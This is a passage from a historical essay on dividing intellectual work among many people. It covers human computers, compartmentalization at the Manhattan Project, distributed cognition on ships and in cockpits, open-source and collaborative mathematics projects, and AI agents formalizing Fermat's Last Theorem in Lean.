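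These workers also knew what they were making. One of them, Louis Saget, wrote to de Prony to ask for a raise because he could compute 200 logarithms a day. He knew the numbers were logarithms, though he may not have known how the formulas worked.

The project finished its calculations around 1796, but nobody ever published the full tables. The collapse of France's paper money stopped the printing. A later plan to publish jointly with Britain also failed, probably because the British still divided the right angle into 90 degrees. The computers had done what de Prony asked, but their superiors had chosen to calculate everything in a system that few people would use.

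### Copying and checking

In Britain, human computers had already been working separately for decades. From 1765 the Astronomer Royal, Nevil Maskelyne, ran a small network of them to prepare the *Nautical Almanac*, whose tables let sailors work out their longitude from the position of the Moon. The computers worked at home from his written instructions. Two people calculated the same month's figures independently, and a third, the comparer, looked for disagreements (Croarken, 2003, *Tabulating the heavens*).

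The comparer once discovered that two computers had been copying from each other, and Maskelyne dismissed them. If each computer gets one entry in a hundred wrong, two working independently will both be wrong about once in 10,000 entries, and they will seldom make the same mistake. If one copies the other, all 100 mistakes in those 10,000 entries get past the comparer. The work was tedious and badly paid, according to Royal Museums Greenwich, so the temptation to copy is easy to understand. Publishers of tables copied on a larger scale. Thirteen sets of logarithms printed in London between 1633 and 1822 shared the same six errors.

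The Mathematical Tables Project, the largest human computing organization, began work in New York in 1938. The Works Progress Administration, a Depression-era agency that created jobs for the unemployed, set up the project, which had 450 staff by 1940, according to NIST, the US standards institute. Gertrude Blanch, a mathematician with a doctorate, directed the technical work. Her planning committee broke each calculation into steps, one group did the arithmetic, and another checked it. The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, reports that readers found few if any errors in the published tables.

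The historian David Grier describes how little some of these workers needed to know. They wrote positive numbers in black and negative numbers in red, and one group did only addition. That group had a poster with its rules: black plus black makes black, red plus red makes red, and a sheet with one of each goes to the group that did subtraction. The workers doing addition did not have to understand negative numbers, because the rules specified exactly which cases to pass on.

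The project is better evidence of reliability than of efficiency. The agency wanted to employ as many people as possible, so most workers used pencil and paper even though desk calculators were common.

These projects had three advantages. Mathematicians already knew a procedure that would give the answer, the worksheets specified what each person received and returned, and checking a result took much less skill than working out how to get it. Babbage calculated that a machine could reduce de Prony's staff from 96 to 12, mainly by replacing the bottom section, whose members only added and subtracted. Human computers show that people can carry out divided work with very little understanding of the whole, although the people who devised the division had to understand much more of it.

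### Need to know

De Prony left the theory out because his computers did not need it. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project to build the first atomic bombs, limited what people knew mainly to keep secrets, but he also thought it made them more efficient by keeping their minds on their own work. His rule, he wrote in his 1962 memoir *Now It Can Be Told*, was that each person should know "everything he needed to know to do his job and nothing else". This practice is called compartmentalization, or need-to-know.

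Many of the scientists disagreed. At Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, the director Robert Oppenheimer wanted researchers to discuss problems across the whole project. Edward Condon, his deputy, resigned after about six weeks in 1943, partly over the security rules. Groves reluctantly accepted a compromise. The army isolated the laboratory and censored its mail, but scientific staff could talk freely within it and attend a weekly colloquium. The physicist Robert Serber began his lectures to new arrivals by telling them they were there to build a bomb.

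The laboratory had intended to make a plutonium bomb by firing one piece of plutonium into another, as in a gun. In 1944 Emilio Segrè's group found that plutonium made in a reactor gave off so many stray neutrons that the chain reaction would start too early and the bomb would fizzle. Within months, Oppenheimer abandoned the plutonium gun and reorganized the laboratory around implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze the plutonium from all sides. Seth Neddermeyer had been pressing for implosion since the laboratory's first discussions in April 1943, when most of his colleagues were skeptical.

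This supports Oppenheimer's side of the dispute, though not conclusively. Segrè's measurement was so plainly important that Oppenheimer would probably have acted on it even in a strictly compartmentalized laboratory. Open discussion may have mattered more earlier, when it let Neddermeyer see a possible alternative to the gun. It also had a serious drawback, because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who took full part in the theoretical work, passed the implosion design to the Soviet Union.

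### The operators and the scientists

Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, was much closer to what Groves wanted. One of its plants used magnetic machines called calutrons to separate uranium-235, the kind needed for a bomb, from the more common uranium-238. The operators were mostly young local women with a high school education. They watched meters and turned knobs to keep the readings within set limits, and their supervisors did not tell them what the machines made.

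Kenneth Nichols, the army officer who oversaw Oak Ridge, wrote in his 1987 memoir *The Road to Trinity* that these operators were producing more than the scientists who developed the calutron. Ernest Lawrence, the physicist who invented the machine, agreed to a production race, and his scientists lost. Nichols explained that the scientists could not resist investigating the cause of every small movement of the dials, while the operators just corrected it.

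The story resembles de Prony's remark about his least educated computers and has a similar weakness, since it comes from a manager who was responsible for the winning side and was recalling it more than forty years later. It is still plausible. If a reading drifts harmlessly many times a day, an operator who stops to explain each drift will lose production.

But the operators took over machines that already worked fairly well, because scientists from Lawrence's laboratory had run them first to remove faults. When the first large set of calutrons failed in late 1943, engineers had to open the magnets, where they found rust and dirt causing short circuits. Operators could not have fixed this by adjusting the controls. The scientists' habit of investigating small fluctuations wasted time when the machines were running well, but it was also how they had made the machines reliable enough to hand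 over.

### Feynman's computing group

The physicist Richard Feynman told a story that supports the opposite conclusion. Los Alamos needed long calculations of how an implosion would develop, and it first tried doing them with a room of women using mechanical calculators. Each woman performed one operation. One, for instance, only cubed the numbers that arrived on cards and passed them on. Feynman recalled in a 1975 talk, *Los Alamos from Below*, that the group matched the predicted speed of the laboratory's new IBM punched-card machines until the women got tired.

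The army then sent technically gifted young soldiers to run the IBM machines, without telling them what the numbers meant. When Feynman took over the group, Oppenheimer got permission for him to explain the project to them. Feynman said they completed three problems in the nine months before he explained it and nine in the three months after, which is nine times as fast.

They worked nights without supervision and changed the procedure. Each problem was a deck of cards that went through the machines many times, so they ran several decks at once, each in a different color and at a different stage. They also found a quick way to repair mistakes. An error on one card affected only the neighboring cards in the next cycle, then their neighbors in the cycle after that. So the group could rerun a small deck of the cards around the error, catch up with the main deck and replace the bad cards.

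It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from knowing the purpose. Feynman had just replaced a leader who, by his account, had become distracted by playing with the machines. Running several decks at once would have raised output anyway, and an expert could have taught the soldiers to do it without mentioning a bomb. Motivation may have mattered as much as understanding, since the soldiers had just learned that their work might help win the war. The figures also come from a single talk that Feynman, who was famous for his storytelling, gave thirty years later.

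Even so, the story is consistent with the one about the calutrons. The calutron operators did well at keeping readings within limits that others had set. The soldiers became faster largely by finding a better procedure, which the operators' job gave them little chance to do.

### Uranium in water

Feynman's other story is about safety. Segrè visited Oak Ridge to check how the plant was measuring the purity of its uranium, and saw workers moving containers of uranium dissolved in water. They planned to handle the enriched uranium the same way. The officers in charge knew roughly how much uranium a bomb would need and assumed that smaller amounts were safe.

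That assumption fails in water, which slows neutrons, because slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium-235. A bare metal sphere of nearly pure uranium-235 must weigh about 50 kilograms to sustain a chain reaction, but less than one kilogram can be enough when dissolved in water. The radiation could kill everyone nearby, even without a bomb-sized explosion.

Los Alamos sent Feynman to inspect the plant. His remedies were simple, such as spacing out the containers and adding cadmium, which absorbs neutrons. He argued that people could not follow such rules reliably without understanding how neutrons behave, so he wanted to explain the physics rather than leave only a list of rules like the one de Prony gave his computers. When the officers resisted, he told them, as Oppenheimer had instructed, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff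 there were fully informed, and they gave in.

This story also comes mostly from Feynman, but the physics is well established, and it shows why need-to-know is risky. Each worker had a sensible instruction. The danger lay in how neutrons behave in stored uranium. The people who understood the physics did not know how the plant stored its uranium, and nobody at the plant could have asked about the physics because nobody there knew it mattered. When the procedure for de Prony's logarithms drifted too far, the result did not match the next calculated value, whereas at Oak Ridge the first sign of trouble might have been a fatal accident.

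People can therefore carry out an established procedure well without knowing its purpose. But to notice when the procedure no longer fits, they need broader knowledge or a check designed by someone who has it.

### Leads that nobody combined

The US commission that investigated the September 11, 2001 attacks found the same weakness in intelligence work, with much better evidence. Its 2004 report drew on more than 2.5 million pages of documents and interviews with over 1,200 people.

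In January 2000, the CIA learned that a suspected terrorist, Khalid al-Mihdhar, had a US visa. By March it had received a report that his companion Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. Nobody put either man on a watchlist until late August 2001, and both took part in the September 11 attacks. In July 2001, an FBI agent in Phoenix warned in a memo that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. In August, agents in Minneapolis who had not seen the Phoenix memo detained Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student with suspicious plans. Senior officials were receiving many warnings of a major attack, but nobody working on these leads connected them to the warnings.

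Rules about sharing information made matters worse. When the FBI finally began looking for al-Mihdhar, an analyst told an experienced criminal investigator that he could not join the search because of restrictions on sharing intelligence with criminal investigators. The commission concluded that the people involved had misunderstood the restrictions.

The commission criticized need-to-know for assuming that people can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. De Prony could tell, because the formula determined what each computer would need. The agents in Phoenix had no such formula, and could not have known that a colleague in Minneapolis would need their memo a month later.

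The commissioners knew in hindsight which few leads mattered, while analysts in 2001 had to pick them out from many that led nowhere. Sending every report to everyone would have run into the limit Simon described, because each analyst could read only a small part of what arrived. Partly for this reason, the commission recommended shared, searchable databases, where an analyst could find a relevant report even if its author didn't know whom to send it to. Such databases help an analyst who already suspects a connection and knows what to search for.

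## Distributed cognition in crews and control rooms

People who work in the same room see and hear one another's work, so they can learn things they were not looking for, unlike analysts searching a database. The anthropologist and cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins studied how this happens on ships' bridges and in airliner cockpits. He is the main proponent of distributed cognition, the view that a group and its instruments can compute as a single system, just as each member can.

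Psychologists usually ask how one person takes in, stores and transforms information. The encyclopedia entry *Cognition, Distributed* asks the same questions about systems that can be larger than one person. *Distributed Cognition*, by Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh, describes thinking as spread across the members of a group, between people and objects, and over time, as when someone does part of a job early to make a later part easier.

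The debate over group knowledge is about who has good reason to believe a result. Hutchins asks how the result gets made, and he can answer that without settling who knows it. Distributed cognition does not require a division of labor among people. A pilot flying alone, for example, distributes the task of remembering a speed by sliding a marker along the speed dial to the number needed later.

### Fixing a ship's position

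In the early 1980s Hutchins observed the navigation team of a US Navy helicopter carrier, which he calls the *Palau* in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995). The ship had no satellite navigation, and near shore the navy wanted a new position every few minutes. One person can do the work if there is time. Close to land there isn't, so the team shares it:

1. The senior quartermaster, who keeps the chart, chooses three landmarks that appear on it.
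2. When the recorder gives the signal, sailors on the sides of the ship point their sights at the landmarks. Each reads a bearing, the landmark's direction in degrees clockwise from north, off a scale.
3. They report the bearings by telephone, and the recorder writes them in a log.
4. The quartermaster sets each number on a protractor and draws a line through that landmark on the chart.
5. The ship is where the lines cross.

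The quartermaster finds where two of the lines cross by drawing them instead of solving a pair of equations containing the tangents of the bearings. Two lines give a position, and the third is a check. If somebody has misread a bearing, the lines usually form a large triangle instead of nearly meeting at a point, so the quartermaster can see that there is an error before finding its source.

AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of a 1990 chapter by Hutchins, gives another example, called the three-minute rule. To find a ship's speed in knots (nautical miles per hour), a sailor measures how many yards the ship has traveled in three minutes and divides by 100. If it has gone 1,200 yards, its speed is about 12 knots. The rule works because three minutes is a twentieth of an hour and a nautical mile is roughly 2,000 yards, so each knot of speed adds about 100 yards. The sailor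 doesn't need to know this to use the rule. Hutchins argues that such tools replace the arithmetic with a task in which the answer is easy to see, rather than making people better at arithmetic.

The crew's routine work is good evidence for premise 2. A sailor at the sights has to recognize a lighthouse and read a scale, and can do both without seeing the chart.

### Losing the gyrocompass

On one return to port, an engineering breakdown cut the *Palau*'s power while it was entering the harbor. The ship lost its gyrocompass, the electrically driven compass that tells the sights where true north is. The sailors could still measure a landmark's direction relative to the bow, but somebody then had to work out the true bearing:

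true bearing = compass heading + deviation + variation + relative bearing.

The heading now came from a magnetic compass, which needs two corrections. Deviation corrects for the ship's own magnetism, and variation corrects for the difference between magnetic and true north. In an invented example, the compass reads 20°, deviation is 2°, variation is 14°, and a lighthouse is 50° to the right of the bow, so the lighthouse's true bearing is 20° + 2° + 14° + 50° = 86°. Forgetting the deviation would shift the line on the chart by about 65 meters for a landmark one nautical mile away, which matters in a narrow channel.

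Doing the whole sum for each of three landmarks takes nine additions. Adding the first three terms once, to get the ship's true heading, cuts this to five. But the team had no agreed way of sharing the sum. The recorder and the quartermaster tried various arrangements, and at first they left out deviation. They eventually settled into a stable division of the arithmetic, and the ship anchored safely.

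Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, argues that this division arose without design, as each man adjusted to what seemed to be the demands of his own task. Some of the team's response did come from conscious thought. But Hutchins concludes that the organization discovered the arrangement before any of the participants did, though they may have understood it afterward.

Marengo and Dosi's searchers could not tell which components of a problem belonged together, so it is encouraging that two men under pressure found a workable split without a plan. But their problem was unusually easy to split. Addition gives the same total in any order, so almost any division works if each term is added exactly once. They could also check their work within minutes by seeing whether their three lines nearly met. The company with the small wing and the light engine had neither a problem that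 was so easy to divide nor such a quick way to check its result.

The claim that nobody planned the division is also hard to establish. Hutchins inferred it from detailed records of what the men said and did, and those records might show little sign of a man who worked out a better order for adding the numbers in his head.

The men could adjust to each other because they worked close together and could hear each other's partial results. Hutchins uses the term "horizon of observation" for the part of the team's work that a member can see or hear. Members also knew one another's jobs, since sailors typically move through several positions during their careers. A recorder who has taken bearings knows that a lighthouse bearing 80° a few minutes ago is unlikely to bear 180° now. *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles*, a page from the University of St Andrews, adds that the close quarters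 let senior staff oversee junior staff.

Hutchins found that team members often helped with one another's tasks, and that the real division of labor differed greatly from the official one. He argues that their overlapping knowledge made the team robust when one person or instrument failed. Specialists who knew only their own steps might have fixed the ship's position just as well while the gyrocompass worked, but they would have had more trouble reorganizing after it failed.

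### How a cockpit remembers

As an airliner slows to land, the crew extends panels on the wings called slats and flaps, which let the plane fly slowly without stalling. The right speed for each change in wing shape depends on the plane's weight, so the crew has to work out a new set of speeds for every landing and remember them while doing other things.

*How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (Hutchins, 1995) follows these numbers through the cockpit of an MD-80, a mid-sized jet. About half an hour before landing, the pilot who is not flying reads the plane's weight from a display and finds the matching card in a booklet. The card for 122,000 pounds gives 227 knots as the lowest safe speed for maneuvering with slats and flaps retracted, 177 with only the slats extended, and 128 as the landing speed with flaps fully extended. This pilot props up the card where both can see it and reads the speeds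 aloud. Each pilot then slides small markers around the edge of a speed dial to those speeds.

From then on, neither pilot needs to recall the numbers. When the needle nears a marker, the pilot flying calls for the next flap setting and the other pilot moves the handle. For the final approach, a wider marker shows the target speed. Its base covers about ten knots on the dial, so the plane is within five knots of the target whenever the needle points anywhere on the base. Pilots use the marker this way although its designers never planned it. An engineer told Hutchins that the specifications for a similar dial on Boeing jets did not set the width of the base.

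The two pilots also check each other. Each compares both sets of markers with the card, and the pilot who moves the flap handle can see whether the speed is right for the setting the other pilot has called for. Hutchins thinks the airline originally divided this task so that the pilot flying could keep both hands on the controls, and that the extra check was a side effect.

Hutchins based this account on airline manuals, his own flying experience and more than 100 flights as an observer. He never saw a crew fail to set the speeds, though he notes that this sometimes happens and that the results occasionally make headlines. He explains how the checks can catch an error, but he did not measure how often they do. A later paper, *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)*, argues that Hutchins's account does not adequately describe the cockpit as a joint system.

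### Does the group think?

The psychologist Floyd Allport wrote in 1924 that the psychology of groups is "essentially and entirely" a psychology of individuals. Baumeister, Ainsworth and Vohs (2016) quote him and disagree in *Groups more or less than the sum of their members*. They argue that relationships among people do not reduce to the properties of each person, citing markets as an example. But someone who agrees with Allport could accept that relationships matter and still hold that all the thinking happens in individual heads.

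In *Naval Collective Intelligence*, a 1998 review of Hutchins's book, Shalizi argues that the chart in the navigation study is something the quartermaster looks at, and that calling it part of the ship's mind adds nothing. Shalizi's reason is that every representation Hutchins describes belongs to an identifiable person, unlike in a brain, where nobody can assign an idea to a single neuron. Shalizi also thinks conventional psychology could explain everything in the study by treating the team as a special environment in which individuals solve problems.

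One reply, from Hutchins's cockpit paper, is that even a complete theory of human memory would not explain how the crew gets the speeds right, because much of the remembering consists of reading cards and comparing a needle with a marker. The theory would, however, explain why the cockpit needs so many cards and markers.

Hutchins is right that a researcher who studied only the pilots' memories would miss most of what keeps the plane at a safe speed. But this doesn't make the cockpit a thinker, and Shalizi's point about the chart still holds. The gyrocompass episode is the hardest case for Shalizi, because the new division of the sum seems to have existed before anyone had thought of it. Yet people walking across a lawn can also make a path without anyone planning it, and nobody concludes that they think as a group. Hutchins later shifted his focus from single extended minds to the wider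 cultural setting in which people think, in *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition* (2013).

### Overhearing in a control room

Heath and Luff (1992), in *Collaboration and control*, studied the control rooms of London Underground lines. A controller manages the trains, and an information assistant sitting nearby makes announcements to passengers. When a delay leaves a gap in the service, the controller may call a driver to turn a train back before the end of the line. The assistant overhears the controller's side of the call, works out which passengers will have to change trains, and starts the announcement without waiting for instructions. Controllers also talk through timetable changes aloud as they make them, which lets colleagues follow without being interrupted.

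The assistant can infer from half a telephone call that someone needs to make an announcement, but only because the assistant knows enough about the controller's job. Someone unfamiliar with the railway could hear the same words and not realize that an announcement was needed.

The overheard call is part of the interface between the two jobs by Parnas's definition, because the assistant relies on it. But nobody wrote it down, so a manager could remove it by accident, for instance by moving the assistant to another room or replacing the controller's calls with typed messages. Heath and Luff (2009) note in *Team work* that people who build technology for teams tend to start from formal descriptions of roles and tasks. Such a description would include the assistant's task of informing passengers, but could easily omit how the assistant finds out what to tell them.

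### How much should each person hear?

Hearing everything would take too much attention. Helena Miton and Joshua Jackson, who study how people and organizations cope with complicated technology, have described ways to divide mental work among people, many of which reduce what each person has to remember or take in.

Their best-known example is the checklist. In *How Technology Can Evolve Without Overwhelming Our Brainpower*, a Stanford article about their work, Harrison (2025) describes how Boeing's new four-engine bomber crashed at an army flying competition in 1935 with an experienced test pilot at the controls. The crew had forgotten to release a lock on the control surfaces. The army then gave pilots a card listing the steps for takeoff, flight and landing, and they flew the bomber 1.8 million miles without an accident. Pilots surely also became more familiar with the plane, so the card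 may not explain all of the improvement, but a written list is an obvious way to keep crews from forgetting steps.

Miton and Jackson argue that techniques such as checklists and simpler controls help people keep up with complicated machines and also encourage the development of new ones. These techniques made flying safer, which encouraged investment in more advanced aircraft that people then had to find new ways to manage. A drawback is that a simple interface lets more people use a machine without understanding it, which Miton considers a worthwhile trade.

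Spreading work also creates a need for coordination. Air traffic controllers overlap their shifts so that those leaving can explain the current situation to their replacements. When Google tried to do without middle managers in 2002, programmers began taking questions about their responsibilities to Larry Page, one of the company's founders, and the managers soon returned.

Checklists and simple controls support premise 2, because they let people do a job well while knowing less about the rest of the system. Overlapping shifts and managers suggest that somebody still has to know more than any single task requires. A rule against unrelated conversation during landing combines the two approaches. It spares the pilots distractions, but one pilot must still call out when the speed is wrong. Whoever writes such a rule has to decide in advance what counts as unrelated, which decades of experience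 make fairly easy for a landing. The *Palau*'s officers would have found it much harder to list what the recorder needed to hear after the gyrocompass failed.

People on the ship, in the cockpit and in the control room are assigned narrow tasks but can see beyond them. An organization chart would show a sailor passing a bearing to a recorder, but not that the recorder used to do the sailor's job, or that each can notice when the other is in trouble. These teams are therefore weaker evidence for premise 2 than their official division of work suggests. How much weaker is unclear, because none of these researchers removed the overlap to see what would happen. Miton says that distributed cognition is easy to describe at length but hard to measure in a way that allows comparison between settings.

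## Open collaboration in software and mathematics

Contributors to open software and mathematics projects choose their own tasks, unlike the *Palau*'s sailors, whose officers assigned them. The contributors often never meet, and a person or a program decides whether to accept their work. Thousands of people have built a working operating system this way, which looks like strong support for premise 2. The strength of that support depends on who divided the work and how much the people accepting it have to know.

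### How a change reaches the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel is the core of the operating system on most web servers and, through Android, most phones. Anyone may propose a change to it. Suppose a programmer fixes a fault in the driver for a Wi-Fi chip:

1. The programmer emails the change to the driver's maintainer and a public mailing list, where other developers comment and often ask for revisions.
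2. The change goes to the maintainer responsible for all wireless drivers, who adds it to a separate copy of the code.
3. That maintainer sends it on, with many others, to the networking maintainers.
4. The networking maintainers ask Linus Torvalds, who started Linux in 1991, to merge their whole collection. He does this during the first two weeks of each development cycle.
5. For about seven more weeks Torvalds accepts mainly fixes, and then he releases the new version.

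Linux 6.19 came out in February 2026 with 14,344 changes from 2,141 developers, 333 of them first-time contributors (Corbet, 2026, *Development statistics for 6.19*). The cycle lasted about ten weeks, so Torvalds would have had to read about 200 changes a day to check them all. Instead, he relies on maintainers he trusts, and they rely on others.

Someone who writes a driver can ignore most of the kernel, but kernel developers hide less from one another than Parnas recommended. They keep the interface to ordinary programs stable but refuse to freeze the interfaces between parts of the kernel. Whoever changes an internal interface is normally expected to update all the code that uses it, including other people's. This is practical only because all contributors can read and edit all the code, which may be why the mirroring review found so many open projects whose communication did not match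 their code. Linux contributors can work with a narrow view of the kernel most of the time and look further when a task requires it.

### A core of fifteen

*A Case Study of Open Source Software Development* (Mockus, Fielding and Herbsleb) used email archives, change records and problem reports to study the Apache web server. The 15 most active developers made more than 80% of the changes to the code. They made only about two thirds of the fixes for reported problems, and more than 3,000 people submitted problem reports.

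Reporting a fault only requires noticing that something went wrong. Fixing it requires understanding the surrounding code, and adding a feature usually requires knowing how it will affect everything else. Fewer people fixed faults than reported them, and fewer still added features. Most contributors did the work that needed the least context, while a group small enough to keep up with one another by email did most of the development. The study counted what people did, not what they knew, so the core developers may also just have had more time.

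*Two case studies of open source software development* (2002), a follow-up by the same researchers that added the Mozilla web browser, suggested that informal coordination stops working when a project needs a core of more than 10 to 15 people. Mozilla, which was larger, gave each module an owner who had to approve changes.

The Netscape team that reorganized Mozilla's code, rather than the volunteers, divided it into modules. MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin measured the effect in *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs*. Before the redesign, a change to one file could directly or indirectly affect more than one file in six. Afterward it could affect fewer than one in thirty, and Mozilla, which had been less modular than Linux, was now more modular. Volunteers could then work without understanding the whole program, but only because a few people who did understand it had spent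 months reorganizing the code.

### A backdoor that passed review

Many Linux systems use the xz compression tools, which one volunteer maintained for years with little help. Starting in 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful changes. Other accounts pressed the maintainer to share the work, and Tan became a maintainer too. In February and March 2024, Tan released two versions containing a backdoor that could let an attacker take control of a server through SSH, the standard program for logging in remotely.

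Most of the malicious code sat in compressed files that looked like test data, according to Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024). The code that activated it was only in the packages people download to install xz, so anyone who read the public code would have found nothing wrong.

Andres Freund, a database programmer, found the backdoor without setting out to review xz. SSH logins on his test machine were using too much processing power and took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He had also seen strange errors from a tool that checks how programs use memory. He traced both problems to xz and published a warning, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), before the backdoored versions spread beyond a few early releases of Linux systems.

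Review failed here partly because the attacker helped decide what to accept, and partly because reviewers and users were not looking at the same files. Freund succeeded because he could follow a small oddity through several layers of other people's code, which a strict division of work would have made harder. He was also lucky, because he might not have noticed a backdoor that ran half a second faster.

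### When contributions become cheap to write

AI models have made it much easier to write a plausible code change or bug report, but someone still has to check whether it is correct. In January 2026 Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the data-transfer tool curl, announced the end of its cash rewards for security reports, largely because his small team was spending so much time on worthless reports, many of them AI-generated. A few months earlier he had praised a researcher who used AI tools to find dozens of real bugs in the same code. AI had therefore increased both valid and worthless reports, and curl's volunteers had to read them all to tell them apart.

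There is less evidence from Linux. LWN (2026), a news site that covers the kernel, noticed an increase in new contributors to version 7.0 in April but said that any explanation would be a guess. Of more than 12,000 changes then waiting for the next version, 105 were tagged as AI-assisted. That is less than 1%, but it excludes changes whose contributors didn't disclose using AI.

A maintainer can check work less closely when they know the contributor, but they can't do this with a stranger, and polished work is no longer a sign that someone took care over it. Mathematicians have a way to accept work from strangers without trusting them, although their first large open project did not use it.

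### Polymath1

In January 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether many people could solve a mathematical problem together. Ideally, he wrote, they would find a solution with "no single individual having to think all that hard". He asked participants to post short, half-formed ideas immediately instead of going away to develop them. Members of a nominal group, by contrast, work alone.

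The problem concerned strings of the digits 1, 2 and 3. Replacing x in a pattern such as 1x3x with each digit in turn gives a "line" of three strings, 1131, 1232 and 1333. The density Hales–Jewett theorem implies that if the strings are long enough, any collection containing at least 1% of them includes a complete line. The same is true for any other fixed percentage. Mathematicians had proved this in 1991 with advanced methods, and Gowers wanted a more elementary proof.

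After 37 days he announced that the group had probably succeeded. He and Michael Nielsen later counted about 800 substantive comments from 27 people, totaling 170,000 words. Reading them at an ordinary pace would take eleven hours, and mathematical writing takes longer to read than ordinary prose.

Participants in Polymath1 did divide some of the work. Those on Gowers's blog looked for a general proof, while those on Terence Tao's blog worked out how many short strings one can choose without completing a line. Within each discussion, though, people read one another's comments and replied within hours. Polymath1 was mostly a fast conversation among people who shared most of the context, so it provides little evidence about premise 2. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) points out that Polymath1 also depended on moderators to review and combine the contributions.

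### A proof as a graph of lemmas

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones. An author can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and other people can then use the theorem provisionally.

When mathematicians formalize a known proof by translating it into Lean, they usually start with a blueprint, a detailed plan in ordinary mathematical language that breaks the proof into lemmas, or intermediate results. Software links each lemma to its Lean version and graphs the dependencies between lemmas, using color to show what remains to be done.

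A 2019 theorem by Hao Huang shows why the parts can be separate. It settled the sensitivity conjecture, a problem in computer science that had been open for almost thirty years. The theorem concerns a cube in *n* dimensions, which has 2^*n* corners. If you choose more than half of them, some chosen corner has at least √*n* chosen neighbors. With four dimensions and nine of the 16 corners, for example, some chosen corner must be next to at least two others. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, divide the proof into three main lemmas:

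1. A certain table of numbers that records which corners are neighbors, with some entries made negative, has 2^*n* eigenvalues (numbers that summarize how a table behaves). Half are √*n* and half are −√*n*.
2. If you delete rows and the matching columns from a symmetric table of size *N*, leaving size *m*, the largest remaining eigenvalue is at least as large as number 1 + *N* − *m* on the original list, counting down from the largest.
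3. In any network, some point has at least as many neighbors as the largest eigenvalue of such a table.

The proof combines the lemmas by keeping only the rows and columns for 2^(*n*−1) + 1 chosen corners. By lemma 2, the largest eigenvalue of the remaining matrix is at least the 2^(*n*−1)th eigenvalue on the original list, which is √*n* by lemma 1. The theorem then follows from lemma 3.

Someone who proves lemma 2 needs to know about tables of numbers but not about cubes. Nobody has to trust that person, because the kernel checks the proof against the exact statement. This is about as close as any human project comes to a decomposition tree. But the hard part was finding this way to split the problem, which has to be done before a blueprint begins. Once Huang had found the right table, the rest of his proof took only a couple of pages.

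### Three weeks and 22 million questions

In November 2023 Gowers, Tao and two colleagues proved the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, which concerns sets that grow only slightly when you add their members together. Tao then led a project to formalize the proof in Lean, and about 25 people finished it in three weeks. He posted lists of open lemmas on a chat forum, people claimed them first come, first served, and he tracked the claims by hand. When another mathematician later improved one of the theorem's constants from 12 to 11, contributors could find the parts of the proof that needed repair by checking which steps Lean now rejected.

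The Equational Theories Project, which began in September 2024 with no finished proof to follow, studied rules for combining two things into a third, written *x* ◇ *y*. It asked which laws about such rules imply which others. For example, *x* ◇ *y* = *y* ◇ *x* does not imply (*x* ◇ *y*) ◇ *z* = *x* ◇ (*y* ◇ *z*), because averaging two numbers obeys the first law but breaks the second. Averaging 0 with 0 and the result with 1 gives ½, whereas averaging 0 with the average of 0 and 1 gives ¼.

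The project covered the 4,694 simplest laws. For each law, the task was to determine whether it implied each of the others, which made 22,028,942 questions in total. By April 2025, more than fifty people using a variety of automated tools had answered them all, with the results checked in Lean.

The problem was already divided into separate questions, like the photographs in the charm experiment, and most of the questions were easy. Computers refuted more than 13.6 million implications with just 524 small multiplication tables. About 8.2 million implications were true, and only 10,657 of these needed a direct proof, because the rest followed from those (if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C). But perhaps two dozen refutations required delicate constructions of their own. The hardest took several months and more than 4,000 lines of Lean from multiple contributors.

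The organizers could not draw up a blueprint in advance, since nobody knew what the proofs would look like. Progress came when somebody found a technique that settled many questions at once, which required looking for patterns across many laws. Software automatically tested each contribution and recorded who had claimed each task, which freed the organizers to help contributors and review their work.

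But Bolan and colleagues say that the organizers, like the lead scientists of a large experiment, need a reasonable grasp of both the big picture and the mathematical details. They regret starting with too few organizers. Contributors developed a theory of one kind of object before anyone realized that Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already included it, and by then replacing the duplicate did not seem worth the trouble. The Lean checks could not have prevented this, since nothing in the duplicate theory was false.

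### Proofs written by AI agents

By 2026 AI agents could do much of this work, and Chen and colleagues built Prove2Me to let them share it. They argue that asking many agents to replace each "sorry" in a shared set of files does not scale, because the agents' edits interfere with one another. On Prove2Me, each statement is separate and nobody can change it after publication. An agent may prove a theorem by assuming others that are still unproved, and those become new tasks. Once all of them have proofs, the original theorem counts as proved.

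Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes the largest test of the idea. The theorem is that *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2, and Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof ran to 129 pages. In August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's Claude formalized a proof in 11 days. The formal proof contains about 29,500 theorems and 13 million lines of Lean. In November, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Anthropic reported doing the same in 30 hours.

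Earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. The agents succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, whose graph of statements helped them decide what to do next. Anthropic did not run a controlled comparison, but the graph plausibly explains the success, since it stored an overview of the project that no agent could keep in memory.

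The agents were also following a published version of Wiles's argument, and they looked beyond their own lemmas. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that they usually had other agents check that a statement was true before working on it, which caught several false ones early. On the fourth day, one agent reviewed a lemma that another had expected to take days and realized that the suggested proof relied on a much deeper theorem, which was expected to take months. To notice this, the agent had to know how the lemma related to the rest of the argument.

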